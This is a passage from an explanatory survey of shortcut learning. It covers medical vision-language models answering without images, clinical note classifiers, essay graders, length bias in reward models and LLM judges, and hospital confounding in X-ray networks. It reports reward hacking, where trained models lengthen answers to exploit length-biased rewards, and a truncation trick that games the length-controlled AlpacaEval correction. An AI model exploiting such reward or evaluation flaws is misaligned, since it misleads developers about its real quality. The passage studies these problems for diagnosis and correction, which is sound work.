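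| Questions | GPT-5, with image | GPT-5, no image | GPT-4o, with image | GPT-4o, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA (1,141) | 86.6% | 82.9% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| NEJM (743) | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| NEJM, image required (175) | 66.3% | 37.7% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions. GPT-4o scored far below that because it often refused to answer, which is the better response when the necessary image is missing. A low score without images can therefore reflect caution as well as an inability to guess correctly.

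*Mirage*, a Stanford study (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026), tested four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six medical and general benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in detail, so a reader could not tell from their explanations that anything was wrong.

That percentage overstates the problem because guessing also earns points. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 63% of its accuracy. The share of its margin above chance that a model keeps is more informative. For example, *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, fell from 53.9% to 36.5% on a test where chance is 25%. It kept 68% of its score but only 40% of its margin. By the same calculation, GPT-5 kept 38% of its margin on the 175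 NEJM questions.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model on partial input, which gives better evidence about the data. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. This shows that the questions and options contain enough patterns to get a top score. It doesn't show that the other models, which scored lower, had used those patterns.

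In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of the input from 7,706 questions in six medical datasets. Average accuracy across 13 configurations of open models was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, 43.8% without the question text and 29.7% with only the answer options.

They then tested whether models with the full input used particular cues. In 101 questions, some wrong options stood out because of words such as "always" or "never", and rewriting those options lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. In another 101, only the correct option specified something like a location or direction, and removing that difference lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. The edits were meant to preserve the medical content and the correct answer, so the drops are direct evidence that models used the wording. The drops are also much smaller than one might expect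 from the no-image scores. But a language model wrote the edits and may have made some wrong options more plausible in other ways.

Better-designed questions can reduce the problem. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, models that weren't given the images scored close to chance. Much of the remaining above-chance accuracy came from medical models that almost always chose "no pathology seen", which is correct only for normal scans.

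### Medical knowledge and memorised answers

A model may answer without the image for reasons other than a shortcut. Suppose a question describes a lifelong smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, and asks for the diagnosis. A doctor who hadn't seen the X-ray would still suspect lung cancer. For language tasks, Poliak and colleagues likewise consider knowledge about the world more defensible than knowledge of a dataset's statistical quirks.

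Medical knowledge probably explains much of GPT-5's 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions, which clinicians in Gu and colleagues' study rated as mostly solvable from the text. A model can legitimately use a patient's history this way, but its score then doesn't measure how well it reads images. Wang and colleagues add that the same feature can be legitimate evidence in one question and a shortcut in another. For example, a chest tube is the right evidence if the question is about the tube, but not if it merely reveals a diagnosis the model was supposed to make.

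The model may also have seen the question and its answer during training, since many of these questions are online. Memorising an answer is closer to overfitting than to a shortcut, but a held-out test can't detect it if the test questions were in the training data. Asadi and colleagues reduced this risk in their ReXVQA experiment by starting from a language model released a year before the benchmark. They could not do the same for the commercial models, whose accuracy rose significantly when the prompt just named the dataset.

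Gu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by replacing the wrong options in the 175 NEJM questions with options from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level expected from guessing. Its score with images rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because the new options were easier to rule out. GPT-5 had therefore relied on the original set of options when it had no image. It could have recognised the set from training or used relationships among the options, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

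Removing every question that a model can answer without the image also removes questions it answered by lucky guessing. Asadi and colleagues discarded questions that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which eliminated 77% of a five-option microscopy benchmark. Three models guessing independently would have eliminated 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of it. After the removal, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This doesn't mean that it can't read microscope images, because the procedure deliberately removed questions it could answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

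The wording of the prompt also affects scores. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as usual. They suggest that the model has two modes of operation, but acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, developers who screen out questions by explicitly asking a model to guess may keep some that models can answer without the image.

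### Swapping the image instead of removing it

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the question is whether the lungs contain fluid, the answer should change when only one of the two patients has fluid, and otherwise stay the same.

Eight openly available systems were asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A medical language model that received no images scored 55.3%, ahead of two systems that did receive them, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). These two had similar scores, but swapping the X-rays revealed different faults. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed some of its answers when the X-ray changed, but about equally often whether or not the condition changed too.

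Three other multimodal systems did use the X-rays, but unreliably. They changed only about half of the answers they had originally got right when the condition was different, and about a quarter when the condition was the same and the answer should not have changed. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

An unbalanced set of questions can hide these differences. In one group of 452 questions, the condition was always present, and the text-only model scored 91.8% because it usually answered "yes". Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes this advantage. On the questions that required the image, the text-only model had a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for the best multimodal model.

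Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that it relies on superficial links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, so GPT-5 must have changed its answer to match the new image in at least 35% of cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the fall could also mean that some of the new images were harder to read.

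Comparing a model's answers with and without the image question by question reveals more than comparing average scores. If the image corrected 12% of answers and made another 10% wrong, accuracy would rise by only two percentage points, although the image had affected 22% of the results. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, separates questions that a model answers correctly only with the image from those it answers correctly only without it. It compared 20 multimodal models this way and found that the specialised medical models got most of their score from questions they also answered correctly without the image.

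### Inferring drug use from drinking

Some inputs lack the necessary information before researchers remove anything. For example, a hospital note may describe a patient's drinking but not record any drug use. A system that extracts facts from the note should report no known drug use. If it reports drug use, it must have inferred this from something else.

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested this with notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Language models had to classify each patient's drug use as "current", "past", or "none or unknown". The table shows how often the models reported drug use when the correct answer was "none or unknown".

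| Model | Patient drinks or used to | No known drinking | Patient smokes or used to | No known smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.1% |
| Llama3-Med42-70B, three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% | 57.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before further training | 73.1% | 37.4% | 74.1% | 33.7% |
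| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on MIMIC notes | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36.4% | 7.3% |

Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol to see whether they caused the errors. Without examples, Llama-3.1-70B got 96 of the drinkers' 145 notes wrong (66.2%) before the deletion and 80 (55.2%) afterwards. The mentions therefore had an effect, but deleting them closed less than a third of the gap in error rates between drinkers and other patients. Something else in the drinkers' notes must explain the rest, perhaps mentions of smoking or the way doctors write about these patients.

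The same model also erred more often about men who drank (71.2%) than about women who drank (53.7%), although Qwen-72B showed the opposite pattern. Asking Llama-3.1-70B to reason step by step reduced its error rate but left a large gap between drinkers (33.8%) and other patients (6.8%).

The models had to report what the note recorded, so they should not have inferred drug use from drinking, even if people who drink are more likely to use drugs. A guess based on similar patients could put a false and stigmatising statement into someone's medical record. In a medical exam question, however, reasoning from similar patients may be what the examiner wants.

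### Does scale remove shortcuts?

Branwen, who investigated the tank story, expects larger and more varied training to gradually eliminate shortcuts, because a cue that works in one dataset or task will fail in others. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large datasets still contain many shortcuts. The evidence here supports Geirhos and colleagues when "larger" means more examples from the same source. SNLI's half a million pairs didn't cancel out the workers' habits, because the workers kept repeating them. The text-only X-ray model learned from about 573,000 questions, and the large number probably made the patterns easier to learn.

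Larger models have not clearly solved the problem either. In the drug-use study, the gap between drinkers and other patients was 37 percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B without examples and 36 for the untrained version of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Niven and Kao argue that controlling for cues matters more with stronger learners, since BERT could exploit subtler cues than simpler models could. But stronger models also get better at the intended task. When given images, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the questions that required them.

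Branwen's argument is strongest for variety, which these studies hardly test. Training on MIMIC notes narrowed Llama-3.1-8B's gap between drinkers and other patients from 36 points to 20, as one would expect if suitable examples weaken a misleading association. Qwen-72B had no gap for smoking, but it was wrong more than half the time in both groups. A larger dataset also isn't necessarily more varied. *Hypothesis-only Biases* found that classifiers trained on sentences from one language model worked much better on sentences from other language models than on those written by people, which suggests that the models leave similar cues. Adding text from several such models could therefore make a dataset larger without making its cues less reliable.

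## Text length as a stand-in for the answer

Length is a potential cue in any collection of texts. A model can use it regardless of the text's content, and researchers can measure it by counting words. But a model's reliance on length is harder to judge than its reliance on a hospital tag or a calibration patch, because longer answers are often better and longer files often belong to sicker patients.

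### Why a patient's file grows

The length of a file reflects past decisions about care as well as illness, because the file grows whenever staff see the patient, order a test or write down a worry. The length of a single note also depends on who writes it and when. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* examined notes written at Oregon Health & Science University between 2009 and 2018. After adjusting for other factors, it found that notes grew 2.4% longer each year and that trainee doctors wrote notes 26.3% longer than other authors did. Copied and templated text also made notes longer. At 2.4% a year, notes grow by about 24% in nine years, so a rule with a fixed length threshold would flag more and more patients even if they were no sicker.

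Notes about new patients were 32.2% longer than notes about returning ones, but a new patient's whole file tends to be short. A model that reads one note could therefore learn to associate longer text with new patients, while a model that reads the whole file could learn the reverse.

### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much doctors' decisions reveal about patients. They tried to predict whether patients would be alive three years later from the records of 669,452 people who had visited either of two large Boston hospitals within one year. They considered 272 types of laboratory test.

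They first ignored the results and looked only at whether a patient had taken a given test. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having taken the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types of test (86%). Patients who had taken the test were more likely to die for 211 of these types and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups.

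The researchers then compared the test results with the timing of the tests. For each type of test, they randomly picked one of each patient's tests and found the previous test of the same type, if there was one. One model received the results of the two tests and any "high" or "low" flags. Another received the hour and day of the week of each test and the time between them. Both also received the patient's age, sex and race, and both could fit curves as well as straight lines, because very high and very low results can both be dangerous.

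They could build these two-test models for 210 types of test. For 36 of them, neither the results nor the timing improved on age, sex and race. For 118 of the remaining 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the results did.

White blood cell counts illustrate why. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order a blood test at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient. They also seldom repeat a test within a day without a reason. Only 78.9% of patients survived when they had a normal count less than a day after their previous test.

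Much of the advantage of timing comes from these repeated tests. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 types of test, and the hour of day was the best for 104. The models were also deliberately simple and left out diagnoses and medicines, which might contain some of the same information as the timing. Agniel and colleagues add that the results of some tests vary over the day for biological reasons, and that a model based on timing might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

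They regard timing as information rather than noise. A test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which the record may not otherwise contain. For 127 of the 210 types of test, a model given both results and timing did better than a model given only one. This is a good reason to use timing to estimate how ill a group of patients is, but a poor reason to use it to alert doctors to a patient they have overlooked. Sepsis alerts that follow doctors' orders have the same problem.

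### Note length in clinical text models

Few published studies seem to have measured how much clinical text models rely on length. The closest documented match to the case-file story is *ISeeU2* (2020), which describes a neural network that predicts death in intensive care from nursing notes. Notes about patients who died were longer than notes about survivors, and the software filled out shorter notes with padding characters, which have no medical meaning. The researchers estimated each character's contribution using approximate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the parts of the input. They found that most of the padding counted as evidence of survival.

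The network had therefore apparently learned to associate short notes with survival. But this kind of analysis, like a heat map, does not show how much of the network's accuracy depended on that association.

Other studies show only that a model could have used text length as a proxy. *Using artificial intelligence to develop a measure of orthopaedic treatment success* used 868 notes about patients with fractures. Notes labelled as treatment failures averaged 5,291 characters, and those labelled as successes averaged 4,673. Surgery was also more common among the failures, which may explain part of the difference.

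Length can also reveal which hospital a report came from, but that helps a model only if the label's frequency also differs between hospitals. In *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports*, report length differed by site, but the share of complex procedures was between 21.5% and 22.2% at every site, so recognising the hospital from report length would have helped a model very little.

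More often, researchers report a model's accuracy on notes of different lengths. *Predicting the target specialty of referral notes to estimate per-specialty wait times* found poor accuracy on very short notes, while *Question-answering system extracts information on injection drug use from clinical notes* found that length made no notable difference. In *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication* (2024), predictions of death in hospital were better with longer input, but predictions of admission to intensive care were worse.

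These results show which notes are difficult, but they don't show whether a model uses length as a cue. Suppose 90% of patients with long files are urgent and 90% of those with short files are not. A rule that labeled every long file urgent and every short file not urgent would be 90% accurate in both groups, so comparing its accuracy on long and short files would not reveal that it relied only on length.

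### Essays and sentence pairs

Schools and testing companies use software to grade essays, and developers usually judge it by how well it agrees with human graders. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word counts in ASAP 2.0, a collection of graded student essays. A straight-line prediction from word count alone would account for about half of the variation in scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50), so training software on those scores strongly favors using length. The correlation is partly legitimate, since students with more to say tend to write more, but it would weaken if students learned that padding an essay raises its grade.

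Language models that grade essays from written instructions may not have learned this link. The same paper attributes the models' errors mainly to how strict they were, rather than to relying too much on length. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) found the opposite error in small models that had seen no graded examples. In 11 of its 12 combinations of model and method, the models' grades fell relative to the human ones as essays got longer. When Qwen2.5-1.5B gave each essay a single overall grade, its grades were on average too high by 22% of the scoring scale for the shortest quarter of essays and too low by 7% for the longest quarter. The paper concludes that these models use length too little, which is a fault only if the human graders were right to reward longer essays.

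Length is also a cue in the SNLI sentence pairs, where Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral sentences tended to be longer than sentences that followed from the caption. The task encourages this because a worker can write a sentence that follows from a caption by leaving details out, but a neutral sentence has to add something the caption doesn't mention.

### How a reward model learns length

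Developers often train language models on people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, and to 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the answer people chose, regardless of why they chose it.

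Suppose the reward model's only input were which of the two answers is longer. If the longer answer wins a share q of the comparisons, the best fit gives it a bonus of ln(q/(1 − q)) points. The bonus is zero when q is 50% and about 0.53 when q is 63%. A real reward model receives the whole text, but if it does not reliably detect what makes an answer good, length is still an easy way to lower the loss.

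Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied this in three sets of preference data in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by readers' votes. RLCD contains automatically generated conversations, in which the preferred reply came from a more favourable prompt. For each set, the researchers fitted a reward model and then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to earn higher rewards. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. The win rates compare the trained model with the same model before this training.

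| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
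| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT has the weakest link between length and human preference but the strongest correlation between length and reward. To find out why, the researchers tracked the reward model's confidence in each comparison as it trained. Confidence stayed close to zero for most comparisons. The model's confident predictions mostly followed length, including most of those that were wrong. A small set of easy examples may therefore have had a disproportionate influence, as one would expect if models learn the most available cue first.

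### How much of the reward gain length explains

Longer answers could earn higher rewards because they are better in other ways. Singhal and colleagues therefore sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from moving to longer answers.

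The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks, because the answers before and after training had few lengths in common. The researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger penalty for departing from the original language model, which kept the lengths closer together. In this comparison, the share of the gain that length did not explain was 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so there was less to gain by lengthening them.

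The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. This worked about as well as the learned reward, as the last two rows of the table show. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. Taking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text than the length-trained model on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive.

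They then tried to remove the cue from the preference data. For each difference in length, they discarded comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This eliminated the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1% and the correlation hardly changed. Discarding comparisons left less training data, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

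Accuracy on the original comparisons can also understate the benefit of balancing, because it includes comparisons that a model gets right by relying on length. On Stack, a language model trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer, compared with 257 for one trained in the ordinary way, and it won 57% of comparisons between the two.

### Correcting an automated judge for length

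Developers also use language models to judge finished systems. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each of a system's answers with one from a fixed baseline model to produce a win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily the wording of a prompt could change that rate. The baseline model, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

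Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits this formula to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term represents how good the evaluated system is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is a weight multiplied by tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. Tanh levels off, so another hundred words matter less when one answer is already much longer than the other. The last step sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate.

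In an invented example with no instruction term, a system's answers are 400 characters longer than the baseline's on half of the instructions and the same length on the other half. The system wins 58% of the first group and 38% of the second, so its raw win rate is 48%.

1. The log-odds for the second group are ln(0.38/0.62) = −0.49. The lengths are equal there, so this is the model term.
2. The log-odds for the first group are ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32, so the length term adds 0.81.
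3. The differences in length have a standard deviation of 200 characters, and tanh(400/200) is 0.96, so the weight on length is 0.81/0.96 = 0.84.
4. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.49 for every instruction, and the corrected win rate is 38%.

On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were fairly short, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while a model with answers nearly twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models in common the evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

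The correction created a new way to cheat, which was to cut a system's bad answers to a few characters and leave its good ones alone, so that the regression would attribute the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, a version of the correction with no limit on the length weight raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a limit reduced it to 12.2%.

The correction also penalizes extra length that is useful. In the invented example, the first group of instructions might have asked for detailed travel plans, and the judge might have chosen the longer answers because the baseline had left out the trains. The corrected win rate would still be 38%, because the regression uses only lengths and verdicts and can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want to compare systems as if their answers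 were equally long.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores medical answers against a list of criteria. A longer answer has more chances to meet them, though a doctor may well want the additional findings it mentions. When the researchers asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. They used that figure to adjust the scores of ten models, but they present the result only as a sensitivity analysis and say that the adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length.

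### Do newer judges still favour long answers?

Studies from 2026 disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and measured a length bias below 0.011 for each. It warns against generalising from this result, which depends on one set of grading instructions and one measure of length bias.

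*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by using specially constructed pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts, so a judge assessing only quality would call a tie or slightly favour the original. Three of the five judges favoured the padded version, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the original (−0.12). When one answer was complete and the other cut short, these four judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so the three that favoured padding could also recognise missing content.

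Judges that accept images may be more susceptible to length. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier answer with the same meaning swayed them more easily than the order of the two answers did. The constructed pairs are better evidence that judges respond to length than verdicts on ordinary answers, where length and quality vary together. But the pairs don't show how often padding changes the outcome of a real comparison.

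### Reward models that penalise length

Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they used a language model to produce an incorrect answer, a correct one of about the same length (171 words on average) and a lengthened version of the correct one (477 words). They checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

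An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with answers of ordinary length, but usually ranked the correct answer first when that answer was lengthened. Several newer models did worse with the lengthened answer, and sometimes scored a short, wrong answer higher. Their developers had trained them on data selected to avoid rewarding wordiness. Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect, and cite a similar observation by Bu and colleagues from 2025.

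One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, also shows why a correlation is not enough to diagnose the fault. Its rewards rose with length on RewardBench2, a broad collection of answers (rank correlation 0.267). A developer who saw only that figure might have added a length penalty, which could make the model handle long correct answers worse.

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models from the inside. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, h, before computing its score. The researchers averaged these lists over the stretched answers and over the ordinary correct ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, p, that stood for wordiness. They then removed the part of h that lay along it:

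corrected h = h − (p · h) p

On RewardBench2, this reduced the older model's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B it raised the correlation slightly, to 0.305, as expected when removing a penalty. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had set five percentage points as the largest acceptable loss, which is generous, since only about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. When each reward model had to choose the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

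### What happens when developers penalise length

Subtracting points for length is simpler, but it can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to raise its reward, and in some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

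They attribute this to training pressure shifting from length to other features the reward model favoured. This fits a result from *One Bias After Another*, where reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Dropping such phrases also saves tokens. Shorter answers may leave less room to work towards a fact, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy.

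Developers can easily miss the side effect because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training leads the language model to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or overcorrects. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed was reported with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

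Correcting for several features at once doesn't avoid the problem if the test stays the same. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, considers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train language models or select their answers, then measuring changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness.

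### A check with word counts

Anyone with the texts, the labels and a model's scores can check whether the model relies on length. The first step is to predict the label from word count alone, preferably by grouping the training texts by length and using the share of positive labels in each group, since the relationship between length and label may not be linear. The AUC of this prediction on held-out texts shows how well a model could do using only length. For preference data, the equivalent is the share of comparisons in which the longer answer is preferred.

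Next, they sort the held-out texts into narrow bands of nearly equal length and calculate the full model's AUC within each band. They can then average these figures, giving more weight to bands with more positive-negative pairs. The clinic from the worked example shows how the overall AUC can be misleading. In 76.5% of its pairs, the patient in need had a long file and the other patient a short one, and in another 22% both files were long or both were short. Suppose a more elaborate model always ranked long files above short ones, but put the patient in need first in 75% of the pairs with files of similar length. Its overall AUC would be 0.765 + 0.22 × 0.75 = 0.93, although its AUC within bands was only 0.75. A model that ignored length could also have an overall AUC of 0.93, but its AUC within each band would be about the same.

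If the AUC within length bands is close to 0.5, the model adds little to a word count. A smaller drop from the overall AUC is harder to interpret. When serious illness makes files longer, patients with files of equal length are also more alike in health, so even a model that reads the medical content correctly will rank them less accurately. A high AUC within bands shows that the model has learned something besides length, but it may still use length to compare files from different bands.

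Testing that directly requires changing the length while keeping the content the same. This is fairly easy with medical notes because much of their text is copied from earlier notes. Deleting the repeated passages shortens a file without removing any facts, so a large change in the patient's score would suggest that the model was responding to length or repetition.

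## Tests at other hospitals and within subgroups of patients

Researchers can only edit a cue they already suspect. Testing a model on different patients can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, because the link between the cue and the label may not hold in a new population. The usual test of this kind is external validation, which uses data from an institution that contributed nothing to training. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical imaging had done external validation.

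### Recognising the hospital instead of the pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and set aside a fifth of the patients at each of those two hospitals for testing. They kept all the Indiana images for an external test. The table shows the AUCs.

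| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its pooled AUC was higher than its AUC at either hospital because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's therefore raises a network's pooled AUC.

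In the invented example about knee X-rays, recognising the clinic was enough for an AUC of 0.63. The effect is larger when hospitals differ as much as these two. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients, 30% of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 3,000 patients, 1% of them with pneumonia. A program that never looks at the X-rays gives everyone at A a high score and everyone at B a low one. Of the 330 patients with pneumonia, 300 are at A, and of the 3,670 without it, 2,970 are at B. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random, there are four possibilities:

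| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Program's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 74% | Right |
| Hospital A | Hospital A | 17% | Tie |
| Hospital B | Hospital B | 7% | Tie |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 2% | Wrong |

The program's AUC is 0.74 + (0.17 + 0.07)/2 = 0.86, although it can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked their real test images by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

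We can use the same table to check the pooled network's score. A network that always ranked A's patients above B's, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the real network did (0.805 and 0.733), would have an AUC of 0.74 + 0.17 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 = 0.93. The real score of 0.931 is therefore about what we would expect from a network that had learned to separate the hospitals but was no better at recognising pneumonia than the networks trained at a single hospital.

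Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, which differed between hospitals. But when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, they found that in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the tokens would so have left plenty of other evidence, perhaps from the scanner's settings or the way the hospital compressed its files.

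This shows that the networks could have used the hospital as a cue. To find out whether they did, the researchers created five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
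|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a case's hospital predicted its label, the better the networks did on the pooled test. The researchers had changed little except the distribution of the cases, so this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the label.

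The evidence that this harmed them in Indiana is weaker. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are wide, and the 95% interval for the lowest AUC there (0.552–0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645–0.819). In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, though the intervals overlap there too. Its pooled score was misleading, but it may still have been the best of the three networks to use in Indiana.

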